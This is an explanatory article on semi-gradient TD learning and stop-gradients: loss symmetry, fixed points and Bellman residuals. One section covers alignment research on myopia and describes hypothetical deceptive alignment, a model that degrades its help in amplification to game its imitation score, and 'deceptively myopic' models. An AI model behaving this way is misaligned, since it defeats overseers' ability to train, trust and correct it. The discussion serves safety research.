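# What semi-gradient training objectives optimize, and what this means for myopic agents

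## What a semi-gradient is and what is meant by a myopic agent

A semi-gradient is an update direction for a machine-learning model, computed by treating part of the training objective as a constant even though that part depends on the model's parameters. Ordinary gradient descent, by contrast, accounts for every way the parameters affect the loss. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, and specifically from temporal-difference (TD) learning, which moves a prediction toward the reward just received plus the learner's next prediction.

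In 2019, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, borrowed the technique of blocking gradients. They hoped that an agent trained this way would not try to exploit certain effects it has on the world. Much of their discussion uses the term "myopia".

### Values and the TD(0) update

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step, the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward r and moves to a next state s′. The agent chooses actions according to a policy, which assigns each state a probability distribution over the available actions. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

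The value function v(s) of a policy is the total discounted reward to expect from starting in s and following the policy from there on. The future from s consists of one reward and then the future from s′, so the value function satisfies a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

v(s) = E[ r + γ v(s′) ]

Here E is the average over the actions that the policy may choose and the states that may follow. With bounded rewards and γ below 1, the equation has exactly one solution. For example, if a state gives a reward of 1 at every step and always leads back to itself, its value with γ = 0.9 is 10, since 10 = 1 + 0.9 × 10.

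A learner does not know v. It keeps an estimate V(s; w), where w stands for the adjustable parameters, and improves the estimate from experience. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, the simplest TD method, TD(0), computes an error

δ = r + γ V(s′; w) − V(s; w)

and changes the parameters by

w ← w + α δ ∇V(s; w)

where α is a small positive step size and ∇ is the gradient with respect to w. The sum r + γV(s′; w) is the target. It is a bootstrapped target: the reward is an observation, but the rest is the learner's own current guess. In the one-state example, a learner that starts from an estimate of 0 and moves all the way to its target each time reaches 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and so on toward 10. Every improvement in the estimate also raises the target.

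The parameters w thus appear in δ twice, in the prediction V(s; w) and in the target's V(s′; w). Gradient descent on the squared error ½δ² would differentiate both and move w along δ(∇V(s; w) − γ∇V(s′; w)), a direction called the residual gradient. TD(0) leaves out the term γ∇V(s′; w). Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026), in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, give this omission as the difference between TD(0) and gradient descent on the squared TD error.

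A learner can store a separate number for each state if there are few states, but with many it needs function approximation, a formula with fewer parameters than there are states. In the linear case, V(s; w) = w·x(s), where x(s) is a list of numerical features of the state, so changing one weight shifts the estimate for every state that has the corresponding feature. Data are on-policy if the states are those that the policy under evaluation visits, and off-policy if they come from some other distribution, such as the logs of an older policy. A target network is a delayed copy of the parameters that supplies the targets. The training code refreshes it only occasionally, and in the version that *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) analyses, only once the current fit is complete.

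### The stop-gradient in code

Programmers rarely write out the TD(0) update by hand. They write a loss and let a software library differentiate it, and the library has to know which part to leave alone. The instruction for this is the stop-gradient. In JAX, a library for automatic differentiation, the function `stop_gradient` returns its input unchanged, but the differentiation treats the result as a constant. PyTorch, a rival library, has an equivalent named `detach`. Shen, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads*, write the rule as a pair of equations: SG{f} = f for the value, and ∇SG{f} = 0 for the gradient. For TD(0) the loss then reads:

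`0.5 * (stop_gradient(r + gamma * V(s_next, w)) - V(s, w))**2`

A worked example in JAX's *Higher-order derivatives*, a page of the library's documentation, makes the difference concrete. It uses a linear value function with weights (0.1, −0.1, 0), an earlier state with features (1, 2, −1), a later state with features (2, 1, 0), a reward of 1 and no discounting. The estimates are −0.1 for the earlier state and 0.1 for the later one, so the target is 1.1 and the error 1.2. With the stop-gradient, the update direction is (1.2, 2.4, −1.2). Without it, the library returns (−1.2, 1.2, −1.2), and the first weight moves the opposite way. Multiplying each direction by a step size of 0.1 gives these results:

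| | Before the step | After the semi-gradient step | After the full-gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the earlier state | −0.1 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Estimate for the later state | 0.1 | 0.58 | −0.02 |
| Target | 1.1 | 1.58 | 0.98 |
| Error | 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

The full gradient removes more of the error, partly by lowering the estimate for the later state, about which the transition carried no new information. The semi-gradient step is computed to correct only the earlier prediction, but it also raises the later estimate, and with it the target, because the two states share features. With a stop-gradient, the update therefore still changes the target, but its direction is computed without accounting for that change.

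The loss value is the same with or without a stop-gradient, so only the code shows which update the learner receives. In the example, the loss before the step is 0.72 in both cases, because the operation changes no values.

Settai and colleagues make the structure visible by giving the two occurrences of the parameters different names. In their frozen-target objective, here in this notation,

H(θ, w) = ½ E[ (r + γ V(s′; θ) − V(s; w))² ]

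θ produces the targets and w is fitted to them. For any fixed θ this is an ordinary regression problem. The semi-gradient is the derivative with respect to w alone, taken at the point where θ and w are equal, so the regression problem changes every time w does. Shen and colleagues use the same construction for stop-gradients in general, well beyond TD learning: they list self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, as well as representation learning, variational inference and the training of fast image generators.

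### Why alignment researchers took an interest

The proposal that brought stop-gradients into alignment began as a search for something to inspect. Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, wanted a property that makes a trained model safe and that an overseer can verify. Verifying behaviour would mean testing every input, so the property had to lie in the model's internal workings. One candidate was indifference: an agent might let people modify it or shut it down because it does not care whether they do. Hubinger assumed that a capable model would plan by searching over the predictions of an internal world model, and pictured indifference as a stop-gradient in that world model, a part through which the search does not optimize. (The analogy came from Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher.)

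Hubinger argued that agents of this kind need not be rare. An agent with preferences about the world has reason to revise its world model to match the world, but no reason to revise the world to match its model. Because it reduces the mismatch only by changing the model, it already has a sort of stop-gradient.

Myopia was one way to use indifference for safety. Hubinger describes a myopic agent as one that "only considers how best to answer the single question ...", and a stop-gradient that prevents optimization outside that question could implement this. The hope was to prevent deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates now so that it can defect later. A model that considers only the present question has nothing to gain from doing so. Hubinger did not think myopia was enough by itself. The task must also be safe to do well, and another method, such as adversarial training (a deliberate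 search for inputs on which the model misbehaves), must deal with other wrong goals. Another problem is that an indifferent planner's search might find a policy that lacks the same indifference.

In the discussion under the post, Alex Turner suggested penalizing a model for gaining power, which he thought would reduce capability less than myopia would. Hubinger replied with the example that best shows the mechanism. In amplification, a human answers questions with the model's help, and the model learns to imitate the human's answers. The model's outputs therefore influence its own training targets, much as V(s′; w) enters the target in TD learning, but they do so through the human's answers.

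A non-myopic model could use that path by giving blank answers whenever the human consults it. The human would then have to work alone and would be easier to predict, because the model would no longer have to predict the effect of its own contributions. Its imitation score would improve while the answers got worse. A myopic model would just try to match the human as closely as possible, which is what the scheme requires, so Hubinger expected myopia to help capability in this setting. The reply ends with the caveat that, without a guarantee of myopia, a competitive model might be only deceptively myopic.

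In TD learning, the stop-gradient is a line of training code that acts on the update, whereas in Hubinger's picture it is a feature of how the trained agent plans, which nobody writes directly. Xu and Hubinger (2021), in *Open Problems with Myopia*, distinguish the two as myopic training and myopic cognition. They write that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but is not sufficient for it, and they concede that nobody has yet defined myopic cognition precisely. An argument about the training update therefore cannot establish by itself how the trained agent plans.

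### Two properties called "myopia"

The word also covers two properties that an agent can have separately.

In one sense of the word, a myopic agent has a short reward horizon, so it gives little or no weight to rewards beyond the current step or episode. In the extreme case, the discount factor γ is 0. Xu and Hubinger call this time-limited myopia and treat it as one instance of a broader class. Their toy environment has a button that gives a reward of 1 in the present episode and reduces reward by 10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the present episode should press it. An agent that holds back is giving up reward now for reward later, as a deceptive model would. More recent work often uses "myopic" in this sense. In *MONA* (Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), for example, agents receive no reward for their future actions and rely on an overseer's approval for foresight. Interest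 in this method continues, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) singles it out from a group of related safety measures, most of which had not been tested on frontier systems.

The other property is a blocked influence, an effect of the learner's output on its later score through which the training code passes no gradient. The path of the effect matters more than its timing. Suppose a forecaster announces that a bank will fail, depositors read the forecast and withdraw their money, and the bank fails that afternoon. The forecast helped cause the failure it predicted within a single scoring period, so shortening the horizon to that period does not remove the incentive to make such forecasts. Blocking the influence would mean scoring the forecast while treating the bank's fate as given. The names for the two properties have overlapped from the beginning. Abram Demski's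 *Partial Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that optimize through one channel of influence and ignore another, notes that Hubinger had been calling the phenomenon "myopia" and Garrabrant "stop-gradients".

A TD learner can have a long horizon while using a semi-gradient. With γ = 0.99, a TD(0) learner predicts rewards a hundred or more steps away, but its update blocks the gradient through the target. With γ = 0, the target is just the immediate reward, so there is no gradient to block, and TD(0) becomes ordinary gradient descent on the squared error in predicting that reward.

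A short horizon and a blocked influence face different objections. Demski, commenting on Hubinger's post, remarked that a system with a one-second horizon would consume all the world's resources in half a second if that served its goal in the next half. This is a reason not to rely on a short horizon, since it is unclear how short would be short enough. With a blocked influence, the worry is whether the block covers every path by which the output can affect the score.

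The question, then, is whether blocking a gradient produces an agent that is both predictable and safe. An agent can be predictable without being safe. Xu and Hubinger also point out that any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, so knowing that an agent is myopic does not guarantee that it is safe.

The first check is whether the update descends any loss. If it does not, the second is what the fixed point is (the setting that already best fits the targets it produces) and how good its predictions are. The third is whether training reaches that point and, if it fails to, which stabilizer helps. The fourth is what changes when the learner chooses its own actions. The remaining checks are about influence. They cover which effects the stop-gradient removes from a forecaster's incentives, how those effects can return, and what tests on trained agents show.

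## Checking whether the update descends any loss

Training code with a stop-gradient still contains a loss, and most programs plot its value during training. Whether the update lowers that loss, or any other, matters because the standard guarantees for gradient descent depend on it. A small enough step along the negative gradient of a loss lowers the loss, so the parameters cannot return to an earlier point. An update that is not the gradient of anything could cycle forever, and Shen and colleagues compare this kind of training to wandering through an M. C. Escher landscape.

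### Separating the two roles of the parameters

The check starts by writing the loss in the frozen-target form H(θ, w), with θ for the parameters inside a stop-gradient and w for those outside. For TD(0), the derivative in w alone is

∇_w H(θ, w) at w = θ: −E[ (r + γ V(s′; θ) − V(s; θ)) ∇V(s; θ) ]

which is the average TD(0) update with its sign reversed.

*TD Convergence* (Asadi, Sabach and colleagues, 2023) uses this form to describe TD learning as a sequence of regression problems. Each iteration approximately minimizes H(θ, w) over w, then copies the result into θ. The variants differ in how much fitting they do before the copy. Plain TD takes one gradient step, TD with a target network takes many, and fitted value iteration, an older method, solves each regression exactly.

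If any of these methods converges, it converges to a point θ* where ∇_w H(θ*, θ*) = 0. Szepesvári (2023), in *TD(0) with linear function approximation*, explains this condition for value functions that are weighted sums of features. For a fixed θ, the regression loss is then convex in w, so its derivative is zero only at a minimum, and θ* is the best possible fit to the targets it produces. With a neural network, the regression is not convex, so the update may be zero at a point that is only a local optimum of the fit.

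Fitting one's own targets as well as possible is different from minimizing H(θ, θ), the loss with both arguments changing together. The two differ in a small example where two states alternate. Leaving the first state gives a reward of 1, and leaving the second gives 0. The discount factor is 0.5, and the data contain both states equally often. The learner has a single weight w and estimates the value of the first state as w and of the second as 2w. The target is then 1 + w for the first state and 0.5w for the second.

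Learning starts at w = 0, where the targets are 1 and 0. The best fit to them is w = 0.2. This changes the targets, and the best fit to the new ones is 0.28, then 0.312, and so on toward 1/3. At w = 1/3 the targets are 4/3 and 1/6, and the best fit to them is again 1/3, so this is the fixed point. But H(θ, θ) has its minimum at w = 0, so the loss rises throughout a successful run, from 0.25 at the start to 0.3125 at the fixed point. Gradient descent on H(θ, θ) would stay at 0 because it accounts for how a larger weight also moves the targets.

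### The symmetry test

An update that fails to minimize H(θ, θ) might still descend some other loss. We can check this without guessing the loss by using the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of component i of the update with respect to parameter j. If the update is a gradient, this matrix is symmetric at every point, because the second derivatives of a smooth loss do not depend on the order of differentiation (the Clairaut–Schwarz theorem). Conversely, if the matrix is symmetric throughout the parameter space, a loss exists.

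Barnard (1993) showed that TD updates fail this test in general, and *Representations for Stable Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites that work for the claim that they are not the gradient of any well-defined objective "except in special circumstances". (*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2019) uses the theorem to show that the usual update for training a policy directly is not the gradient of any loss either.) For a linear value function, one transition contributes the matrix x(s)(x(s) − γx(s′))ᵀ, up to sign. In the JAX example from the previous section, the earlier state has features (1, 2, −1), the later one has features (2, 1, 0), and there is no discounting. The matrix is not symmetric, because the entry in row 1, column 2 is 1 and the entry in row 2, column 1 is −2.

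That single transition does not settle the matter, however, since learning follows the average over many transitions and their asymmetries can cancel. The test therefore belongs on the average update. With a separate estimate for each state, the average TD(0) update is

−A(V − v), with A = D(I − γP)

Here V is the list of estimates, v is the list of true values, and P is the matrix of transition probabilities. D is a diagonal matrix of the share of the data from each state, and I is the identity matrix. The entry of A for two different states s and s′ is −γ times the share of moves in the data that go from s to s′.

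Consider three states that follow one another in a fixed cycle, from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, with equal weights and γ = 0.9. The matrix A is

```
 1/3    −0.3     0
 0       1/3    −0.3
−0.3     0       1/3
```

The target for state 1 contains the estimate for state 2, so the entry in row 1, column 2 is −0.3. The entry in row 2, column 1 is 0 because the target for state 2 does not contain the estimate for state 1. The matrix is therefore not symmetric, so the update is not the gradient of any loss.

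Adding up the update along a closed path also shows that no loss has this update as its negative gradient. If such a loss existed, the total would equal the amount the loss fell along the path, which must be zero because the path ends where it started. But the total is 0.3 for the path that starts at the true values, raises the estimate for state 2 by 1, raises the estimate for state 1 by 1, and then lowers each by 1 in the same order.

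Learning still succeeds in this example. Under small steps, the real part of each eigenvalue of A gives the rate at which the corresponding error decays, and a nonzero imaginary part means that the error rotates as it decays. The eigenvalues here are 1/30 and about 0.48 ± 0.26i. All the real parts are positive, so every error decays to zero, and the complex pair makes the estimates spiral inward. A symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues, so an update that descends a loss cannot spiral like this. The spiral is hard to see in practice because the rotating errors shrink by a factor of about 120,000 in one full turn. This leaves the slowly decaying error for the eigenvalue 1/30, which is shared equally by all three states.

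An update that passes the test descends some loss, but that loss may differ from H(θ, θ) and may have no minimum. A learner with one weight always passes, since a matrix with one entry is symmetric. In the two-state example, with its single weight w, the update descends a parabola with its minimum at 1/3, which is a different function from H(θ, θ). In other problems with one weight, the parabola opens downward, and gradient descent on it sends the weight to infinity.

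For a large network, the full matrix is too big to write down, but one pair of directions can be enough to rule out a loss. We can measure how much a small move along direction a changes the average update along direction b, then swap the directions and measure again. If the two results differ by more than sampling noise, no smooth loss has this update as its gradient.

### Reversible chains

TD does descend a loss in the special case where the matrix D(I − γP) is symmetric. This happens when, for every pair of states s and s′, the data contain as many moves from s to s′ as from s′ to s. A chain that meets this condition under its stationary distribution, the long-run share of time it spends in each state, is called reversible.

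Every two-state chain is reversible, because after crossing from one state to the other, the process must cross back before it can repeat that crossing. Suppose the chance of leaving state 1 is 0.2 at each step and the chance of leaving state 2 is 0.6. The chain then spends three quarters of its time in state 1, and crossings in each direction make up 0.15 of all steps. With γ = 0.9, both off-diagonal entries are −0.135. The result also depends on how the states are weighted. If the training data contain the two states equally often, the entries become −0.09 and −0.27, and the same chain fails the test.

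Ollivier (2018), in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies*, identified the loss. Let e(s) = V(s; w) − v(s) be the error of the estimate in state s, and μ the stationary distribution. For a reversible chain, the average TD(0) update is exactly −½∇L, where

L(w) = (1 − γ) Σ μ(s) e(s)² + γ · ½ Σ μ(s) P(s, s′) (e(s′) − e(s))²

The first sum, over states, is the mean squared error. The second, over pairs of states, is the squared Dirichlet norm, which measures how much the error differs between a state and its successor. An error that is the same in every state adds nothing to it. When γ is close to 1, the Dirichlet term dominates, so TD mostly learns the differences in value between neighbouring states and is slow to correct an error shared by all states.

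The proof depends on the term that the stop-gradient removes. Differentiating L produces two kinds of product: the gradient of the current state's estimate times the error at the next state, and the gradient of the next state's estimate times the error at the current state. TD computes only the first kind. In a reversible chain, each move is as common as its reverse, so both kinds have the same average, and omitting the second only halves their total.

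This argument does not depend on the form of the value function, so Ollivier's result covers neural networks, for which TD can otherwise diverge even on-policy. The continuous-time version of TD then approaches a local minimum of L, as *Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning* (2019) also notes.

Reversibility is a strong assumption, though, because it requires that every possible move can be undone. It fails if an agent can break something or use up a resource. It also depends on the environment, so one cannot verify it from the policy alone. Ollivier regards the result as mainly relevant to navigation problems, where the agent chooses its next location directly and can always go back. In other problems, computing the missing term requires either the true values or a way to sample which states led to a given one, and a learner usually has neither.

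### Gradient splitting

Liu and Olshevsky (2020), in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, explain why TD can work in chains that are not reversible. Any square matrix A has a symmetric part S, the average of A and its transpose. When S has no negative eigenvalues, they call the linear map A(w − w*) a gradient splitting of the quadratic (w − w*)ᵀS(w − w*). The map and half the gradient of the quadratic may point in different directions, but they have the same component along the line from w to the solution w*.

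Their main theorem applies to linear value functions and on-policy data, and it no longer requires reversibility. It shows that the negative of the average TD(0) update is a gradient splitting of Ollivier's L, with e now measured from the estimates at TD's fixed point instead of the true values.

In the three-state cycle, suppose that the estimate for state 1 is too high by 1 and the others are correct. The table gives the direction in which each method changes the estimates:

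| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD(0) | −0.333 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Gradient descent, −½∇L | −0.333 | +0.15 | +0.15 |

TD and gradient descent on L make the same decrease in the estimate for state 1, which is the only estimate that needs correcting here. TD also raises the estimate for state 3, whose target is too high because it contains the estimate for state 1. Gradient descent on L would spread that mistaken increase over both neighbours of state 1. TD would do the same if the process moved either way round the triangle with equal probability, which would make the chain reversible.

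The size of the component toward the solution is L(w), here 1/3. Since L is positive everywhere except at the fixed point, a small enough average step always brings the parameters closer to that point. Earlier analyses bounded this progress from below using only the first term of L, which is 1/30 in the example, a tenth of the true figure. The squared distance to w* therefore falls steadily during training, but the update is not the gradient of that distance, and nobody can plot the distance without already knowing w*.

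Bounds on TD's error usually grow like 1/(1 − γ), but Liu and Olshevsky show that this growth affects only the level shared by all the estimates. The average true value equals the average reward divided by 1 − γ, so they propose using the observed rewards to estimate it separately, then shifting TD's estimates to match.

### The stopgrad regression principle

These results concern TD, while stop-gradients appear in many other objectives. In September 2026 Shen and colleagues published a general rule for finding where such training comes to rest, which they call the stopgrad regression principle. It applies to losses of the form

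½ E ‖ f(x) − SG{ T[f, y](x) } ‖²

Here f is the function being learned, x is an input, and y is a label, the part of the data that may be random given x. The target operator T builds a target from the label and the current f. In the template, f may appear only once outside the stop-gradient but any number of times inside it. T must also be affine in the label, meaning that it is the sum of a part without y and a part proportional to y.

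Under some technical conditions on continuity and on the coverage of the data, f* is a stationary point exactly when

f*(x) = T[f*, E[y | x]](x)

for every input that the data cover. In words, f* is a fixed point of the target operator, once the random label is replaced by its average.

In the proof, f is changed slightly outside the stop-gradient while the target is held fixed. The loss then changes in proportion to the average of the product of f(x) − T[f, y](x) and the change at x. Because T is affine, averaging the target over labels gives the same result as computing it from the average label. For the loss to have no slope in any direction, f(x) must equal this averaged target at every x. If the target contained the square of a noisy label, the averaging step would fail, because the average of a square also depends on the variance.

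TD(0) fits the template. The input is a state, and the label consists of the reward and the identity of the next state. Averaging over the label turns the fixed-point condition into the Bellman equation, and a full step along the semi-gradient replaces f by T[f], which is ordinary value iteration. The principle does not guarantee that a fixed point exists or is unique, but in TD the Bellman equation has exactly one solution. The analysis also assumes that the model can represent any function it needs, so it does not cover the one-weight example above, where the estimates could not match their targets.

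Shen and colleagues developed the principle for flow maps, image generators that turn random noise into a picture in a few large steps. They applied the symmetry test to four flow-map objectives and found that none of the semi-gradients is the gradient of a loss. The true flow map is still the only stationary point of each objective, although two of them need an added standard term that fits the generator's instantaneous velocity. For MeanFlow, one of the four, the true flow map is no longer a stationary point if the stop-gradient is deleted from the loss, so deleting it to obtain a "proper" gradient would train the model toward something else.

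They also used the template to decide where to put a stop-gradient. In the existing Eulerian self-distillation objective, some derivatives of the model were outside the stop-gradient, so the principle could not be used to identify the objective's stationary points. They moved those derivatives inside and trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. With 100 sampling steps, the Fréchet inception distance (a measure of image quality where lower is better) was 2.8, compared with 5.8 for the earlier placement and 4.9 with no stop-gradient. Peak memory was 31 GiB, compared with 50 and 65 GiB. The same change to a related objective gave equal quality at 100 steps but clearly worse images in a single step, so knowing an objective's stationary point does not ensure better results in every setting.

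### What a loss curve does not show

The same analysis explains why the printed loss is a poor guide in TD. Shen and colleagues split the loss into two parts:

printed loss = ½ ‖f − T[f]‖² + variance of the targets

where T[f] is computed from the average label, and the variance, which also carries a factor of ½, is the spread of the targets around their average for a given input. Only the first part is zero at a fixed point. If the variance does not depend on f, it adds the same constant to every candidate, and the candidate with the lowest loss is also the closest to satisfying the fixed-point condition. Shen and colleagues call this case additive label noise. Some flow-map objectives have it, but TD(0) and Q-learning (a relative of TD that learns the values of actions) do not. When the next state is random, the target varies with the learner's own estimates of the possible next states.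 A learner can reduce that variance by making those estimates more alike, whether or not the states really have similar values.

(The split also separates two versions of H. Asadi and colleagues average the target over next states before squaring the error, so their H(θ, θ) is just the first part. The version used here squares first and contains both. The variance depends on θ and not on w, so the semi-gradient is the same.)

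Take two states, X and Y. Leaving X gives a reward of 1 and leaving Y gives 0, and a fair coin decides the next state each time. With γ = 0.9 the true values are 5.5 and 4.5. A learner that starts with an estimate of 5 for both states passes through these points:

| Estimates for X and Y | First part | Variance part | Printed loss | Ollivier's L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
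| 5.28 and 4.72 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.056 | 0.048 |
| 5.5 and 4.5 (true values) | 0 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0 |

This is a two-state chain with on-policy data, so TD descends an actual loss, L, which falls to zero as expected. The printed loss falls at first and then nearly doubles while the estimates keep improving, so a practitioner who chose the checkpoint with the lowest printed loss would get the wrong values.

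In TD learning, the printed loss is therefore not a reliable way to choose between checkpoints, or between runs with different settings. It can rise without training diverging. It can also level off above zero even when the model is large enough, because the variance part remains when every estimate is right. A flat curve doesn't prove that training has finished, because an update that is not the gradient of any loss can in principle keep moving the parameters around a loop on which the printed loss is constant.

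With a target network, the loss curve is useful only between refreshes, while the targets are fixed. During that interval the loss is an ordinary regression loss, and a decrease means a better fit to those targets. Each refresh changes the targets, so loss values from before and after it are not comparable.

Two other measurements avoid the problem. The first is the update averaged over a large sample of transitions, which is zero exactly at a fixed point, although updates from single transitions keep fluctuating there. The second, for on-policy data, is the average squared difference between the estimates and the observed returns, which are the discounted sums of the rewards that followed each state. Returns are noisy, but their noise does not depend on the learner's estimates, so a lower average squared difference means better predictions.

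## Finding the fixed point and judging how good it is

TD(0) can converge even when it isn't performing gradient descent on any loss. For a linear value function, we can calculate the fixed point without running the training. We can then compare the predictions at that point with the best possible predictions using the same features, and with those that training on the full gradient would produce.

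### The projected Bellman equation

TD(0) rests where its average update is zero. The gradient of w·x(s) is the feature list x(s), so the condition is

E[ (r + γ w·x(s′) − w·x(s)) x(s) ] = 0

This is one linear equation per weight. Collecting the terms that contain w gives

A w = b, with A = E[ x(s)(x(s) − γ x(s′))ᵀ ] and b = E[ r x(s) ]

If A is invertible, the only fixed point is w = A⁻¹b. Least-squares TD (LSTD) estimates A and b from recorded transitions and solves for w directly, without a step size.

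The condition also has a geometric meaning. Let TV be the list of average targets, r + γPV, where r lists the average reward in each state. Let Π be the projection that replaces any list of values with the closest one that the features can represent. Distance here is the root mean square (RMS) difference over the states in the data, written ‖·‖. In least-squares regression, a fit is optimal exactly when its remaining errors, multiplied by any one feature, average to zero. The fixed-point condition demands this of the fit to the targets, so at the fixed point

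V = Π T V

This is the projected Bellman equation. The plain Bellman equation V = TV usually has no solution among the representable functions, because the targets TV are rarely representable even when V is. The projection replaces those targets with the nearest values the learner can output.

The distance ‖ΠTV − V‖ is the projected Bellman error. It is zero at every TD fixed point, whether the predictions there are good or bad. We can therefore use it to check whether the learner has reached a fixed point, but not to judge how accurate its predictions are.

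### Three candidate answers

If the features cannot represent the true value function v, the ideal is Πv, the closest function they can represent. A learner can approach Πv by regression on observed returns, but Scherrer (2010), in *Should one compute the Temporal Difference fix point or minimize the Bellman Residual?*, notes that this requires very long trajectories and usually suffers from high variance. Two alternatives need only single steps. They are the TD fixed point and the function that minimizes the Bellman residual ‖TV − V‖, the distance between the estimates and their average targets without any projection.

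The two alternating states from the previous section (rewards of 1 and 0, γ = 0.5, estimates w and 2w) show how much these answers can differ. The true values are 4/3 and 2/3, and no w can match both.

| Candidate | w | Estimates | RMS error against true values | Squared Bellman residual | Squared projected Bellman error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest representable function | 8/15 | 0.53 and 1.07 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.036 |
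| TD fixed point | 1/3 | 0.33 and 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.625 | 0 |
| Residual minimizer | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Each candidate scores best on its own measure. In this example, the residual minimizer does not depend on the reward, because changing w moves the first state's estimate and its target by the same amount.

Scherrer describes all three candidates as projections of v onto the set of representable functions. The ideal, Πv, is the perpendicular projection. The TD fixed point and the residual minimizer are projections along slanted directions that depend on the features and on the process's transitions. Neither direction is the best one in general, but if v is already in the set, both methods return v exactly.

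### How far the fixed point can be from the best fit

With on-policy data, the TD fixed point V_TD satisfies

‖V_TD − v‖ ≤ 1/√(1 − γ²) · ‖Πv − v‖

The proof is short. Averaging over next states cannot increase an RMS distance under the stationary distribution, because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, and because one step of the process leaves the stationary distribution unchanged. Applying T therefore shrinks the distance between any two lists of values by a factor of γ or more. Projection never increases a distance. Since V_TD = ΠTV_TD and Πv = ΠTv, it follows that

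‖V_TD − Πv‖ ≤ γ ‖V_TD − v‖

The line from v to Πv is perpendicular to the set of representable functions, so by Pythagoras

‖V_TD − v‖² = ‖V_TD − Πv‖² + ‖Πv − v‖² ≤ γ² ‖V_TD − v‖² + ‖Πv − v‖²

and rearranging gives the bound.

In the two-state example, TD's error is 1.12 times the smallest possible, and the bound is 1.15. At γ = 0.99 the bound is about 7.1, while a cruder argument gives 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The bound multiplies the error of the best representable function, so the guarantee is strong with good features but nearly useless with poor ones. The bound is also a worst case, and TD often does much better.

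### The residual gradient and double sampling

The obvious alternative to a semi-gradient is to complete the gradient. Leemon Baird proposed this in 1995, and Lee and Yang (2026), in *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control*, credit that work with the first gradient methods for the squared Bellman residual. The attraction was guaranteed convergence, since Baird also had an example in which TD diverges. The gradient of half the squared residual is

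−E[ E[δ | s] · (∇V(s) − γ E[∇V(s′) | s]) ]

where E[ · | s ] is an average over the rewards and next states that can follow s.

This expression multiplies two averages over the next state. The average of a product differs from the product of the averages when the two quantities vary together, and they do here because the same s′ determines both V(s′) in the error and ∇V(s′) in the gradient. An unbiased estimate therefore needs two independent samples of the next state from the same s, one for each factor. A simulator that can return to a saved state can supply both, but a robot in the real world gets only one next state per visit. In a deterministic environment, one sample can be used for both factors because a second would be identical.

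Using a single sample for both factors gives a valid gradient of a different loss, the mean squared TD error, which is the printed loss from the previous section, including its variance part. In that section's coin-flip example, the one-sample method would stop at 5.28 and 4.72 instead of the true values of 5.5 and 4.5.

### The A-split example

A standard example, A-split, shows what goes wrong. Every episode starts in state A and moves to B or C with equal probability and no reward. The episode then ends, with a reward of 1 from B or 0 from C. There is no discounting, and the learner stores a separate estimate for each state, so its estimates can all be exactly right.

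| | A | B | C | Mean squared TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values, found by TD(0) | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/8 |
| One-sample residual gradient | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 |

The reward from B is always 1, so an estimate of 3/4 is wrong. The method produces it because V(B) appears in two errors. It is the prediction when the episode leaves B, where the error is 1 − V(B), and the target when the episode moves from A to B, where the error is V(B) − V(A). Minimizing the sum of the squared errors puts V(B) halfway between V(A) and 1. For the same reason, V(C) is halfway between V(A) and 0.

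With the true values, the estimate jumps by 1/2 when the episode leaves A, because the learner then finds out which way the coin fell. No prediction made in A could have avoided this jump. The one-sample method reduces the penalty for it by moving the later predictions toward the earlier one. The stop-gradient in TD prevents this by letting only the estimate for A move toward the estimate for B or C when the episode leaves A.

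Double sampling gives the right answer on A-split because the exact Bellman residual compares V(A) with the average of V(B) and V(C), so it is zero at the true values. But a small change to the problem makes this method fail too.

In the new version, the episode starts in one of two states, A1 or A2, with equal probability. A1 always leads to B and A2 always leads to C. A1 and A2 are aliased, meaning they have identical features, so the learner must give them the same estimate. The best available estimates are still 1/2 for A1 and A2, 1 for B and 0 for C, and TD still finds them. Every move is now deterministic, so a second sample of the next state always repeats the first, and the exact Bellman residual is the same as the TD error. Minimizing it gives 1/2 for A1 and A2, 3/4 for B and 1/4 for C.

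A learner that sees only features and rewards gets the same data from both versions. It sees the shared starting features, then B or C half the time each, then the matching reward. But the exact residual has its minimum at different values in the two versions, and the learner cannot tell from any amount of this data which minimum is right. It would need to know the underlying states to minimize the exact residual. TD does not have this problem, because A and b are averages of observed features and rewards. Regression on returns does not have it either.

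### What a small Bellman residual guarantees

These examples concern where the minimum lies. A separate matter is whether a small residual, once achieved, implies accurate values. Scherrer starts from another use of Pythagoras. For any representable V,

‖TV − V‖² = ‖ΠTV − V‖² + ‖TV − ΠTV‖²

The left side is the squared residual, and the first term on the right is the squared projected error. The last term measures how far the targets are from the set of representable functions. In the table for the two alternating states, the residual minimizer's squared residual of 0.5 is the sum of a squared projected error of 0.1 and a last term of 0.4, while the TD fixed point's 0.625 comes entirely from the last term. A small residual therefore ensures a small projected error, but the projected error can be zero even when the last term is very large.

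The residual also limits the error in the values themselves:

‖V − v‖ ≤ √C / (1 − γ) · ‖TV − V‖

The coefficient C is large when the process can easily move to states that are rare in the data. The bound holds for every V, with on-policy or off-policy data, as long as the data include every state. Scherrer shows that no similar guarantee is possible for TD in general.

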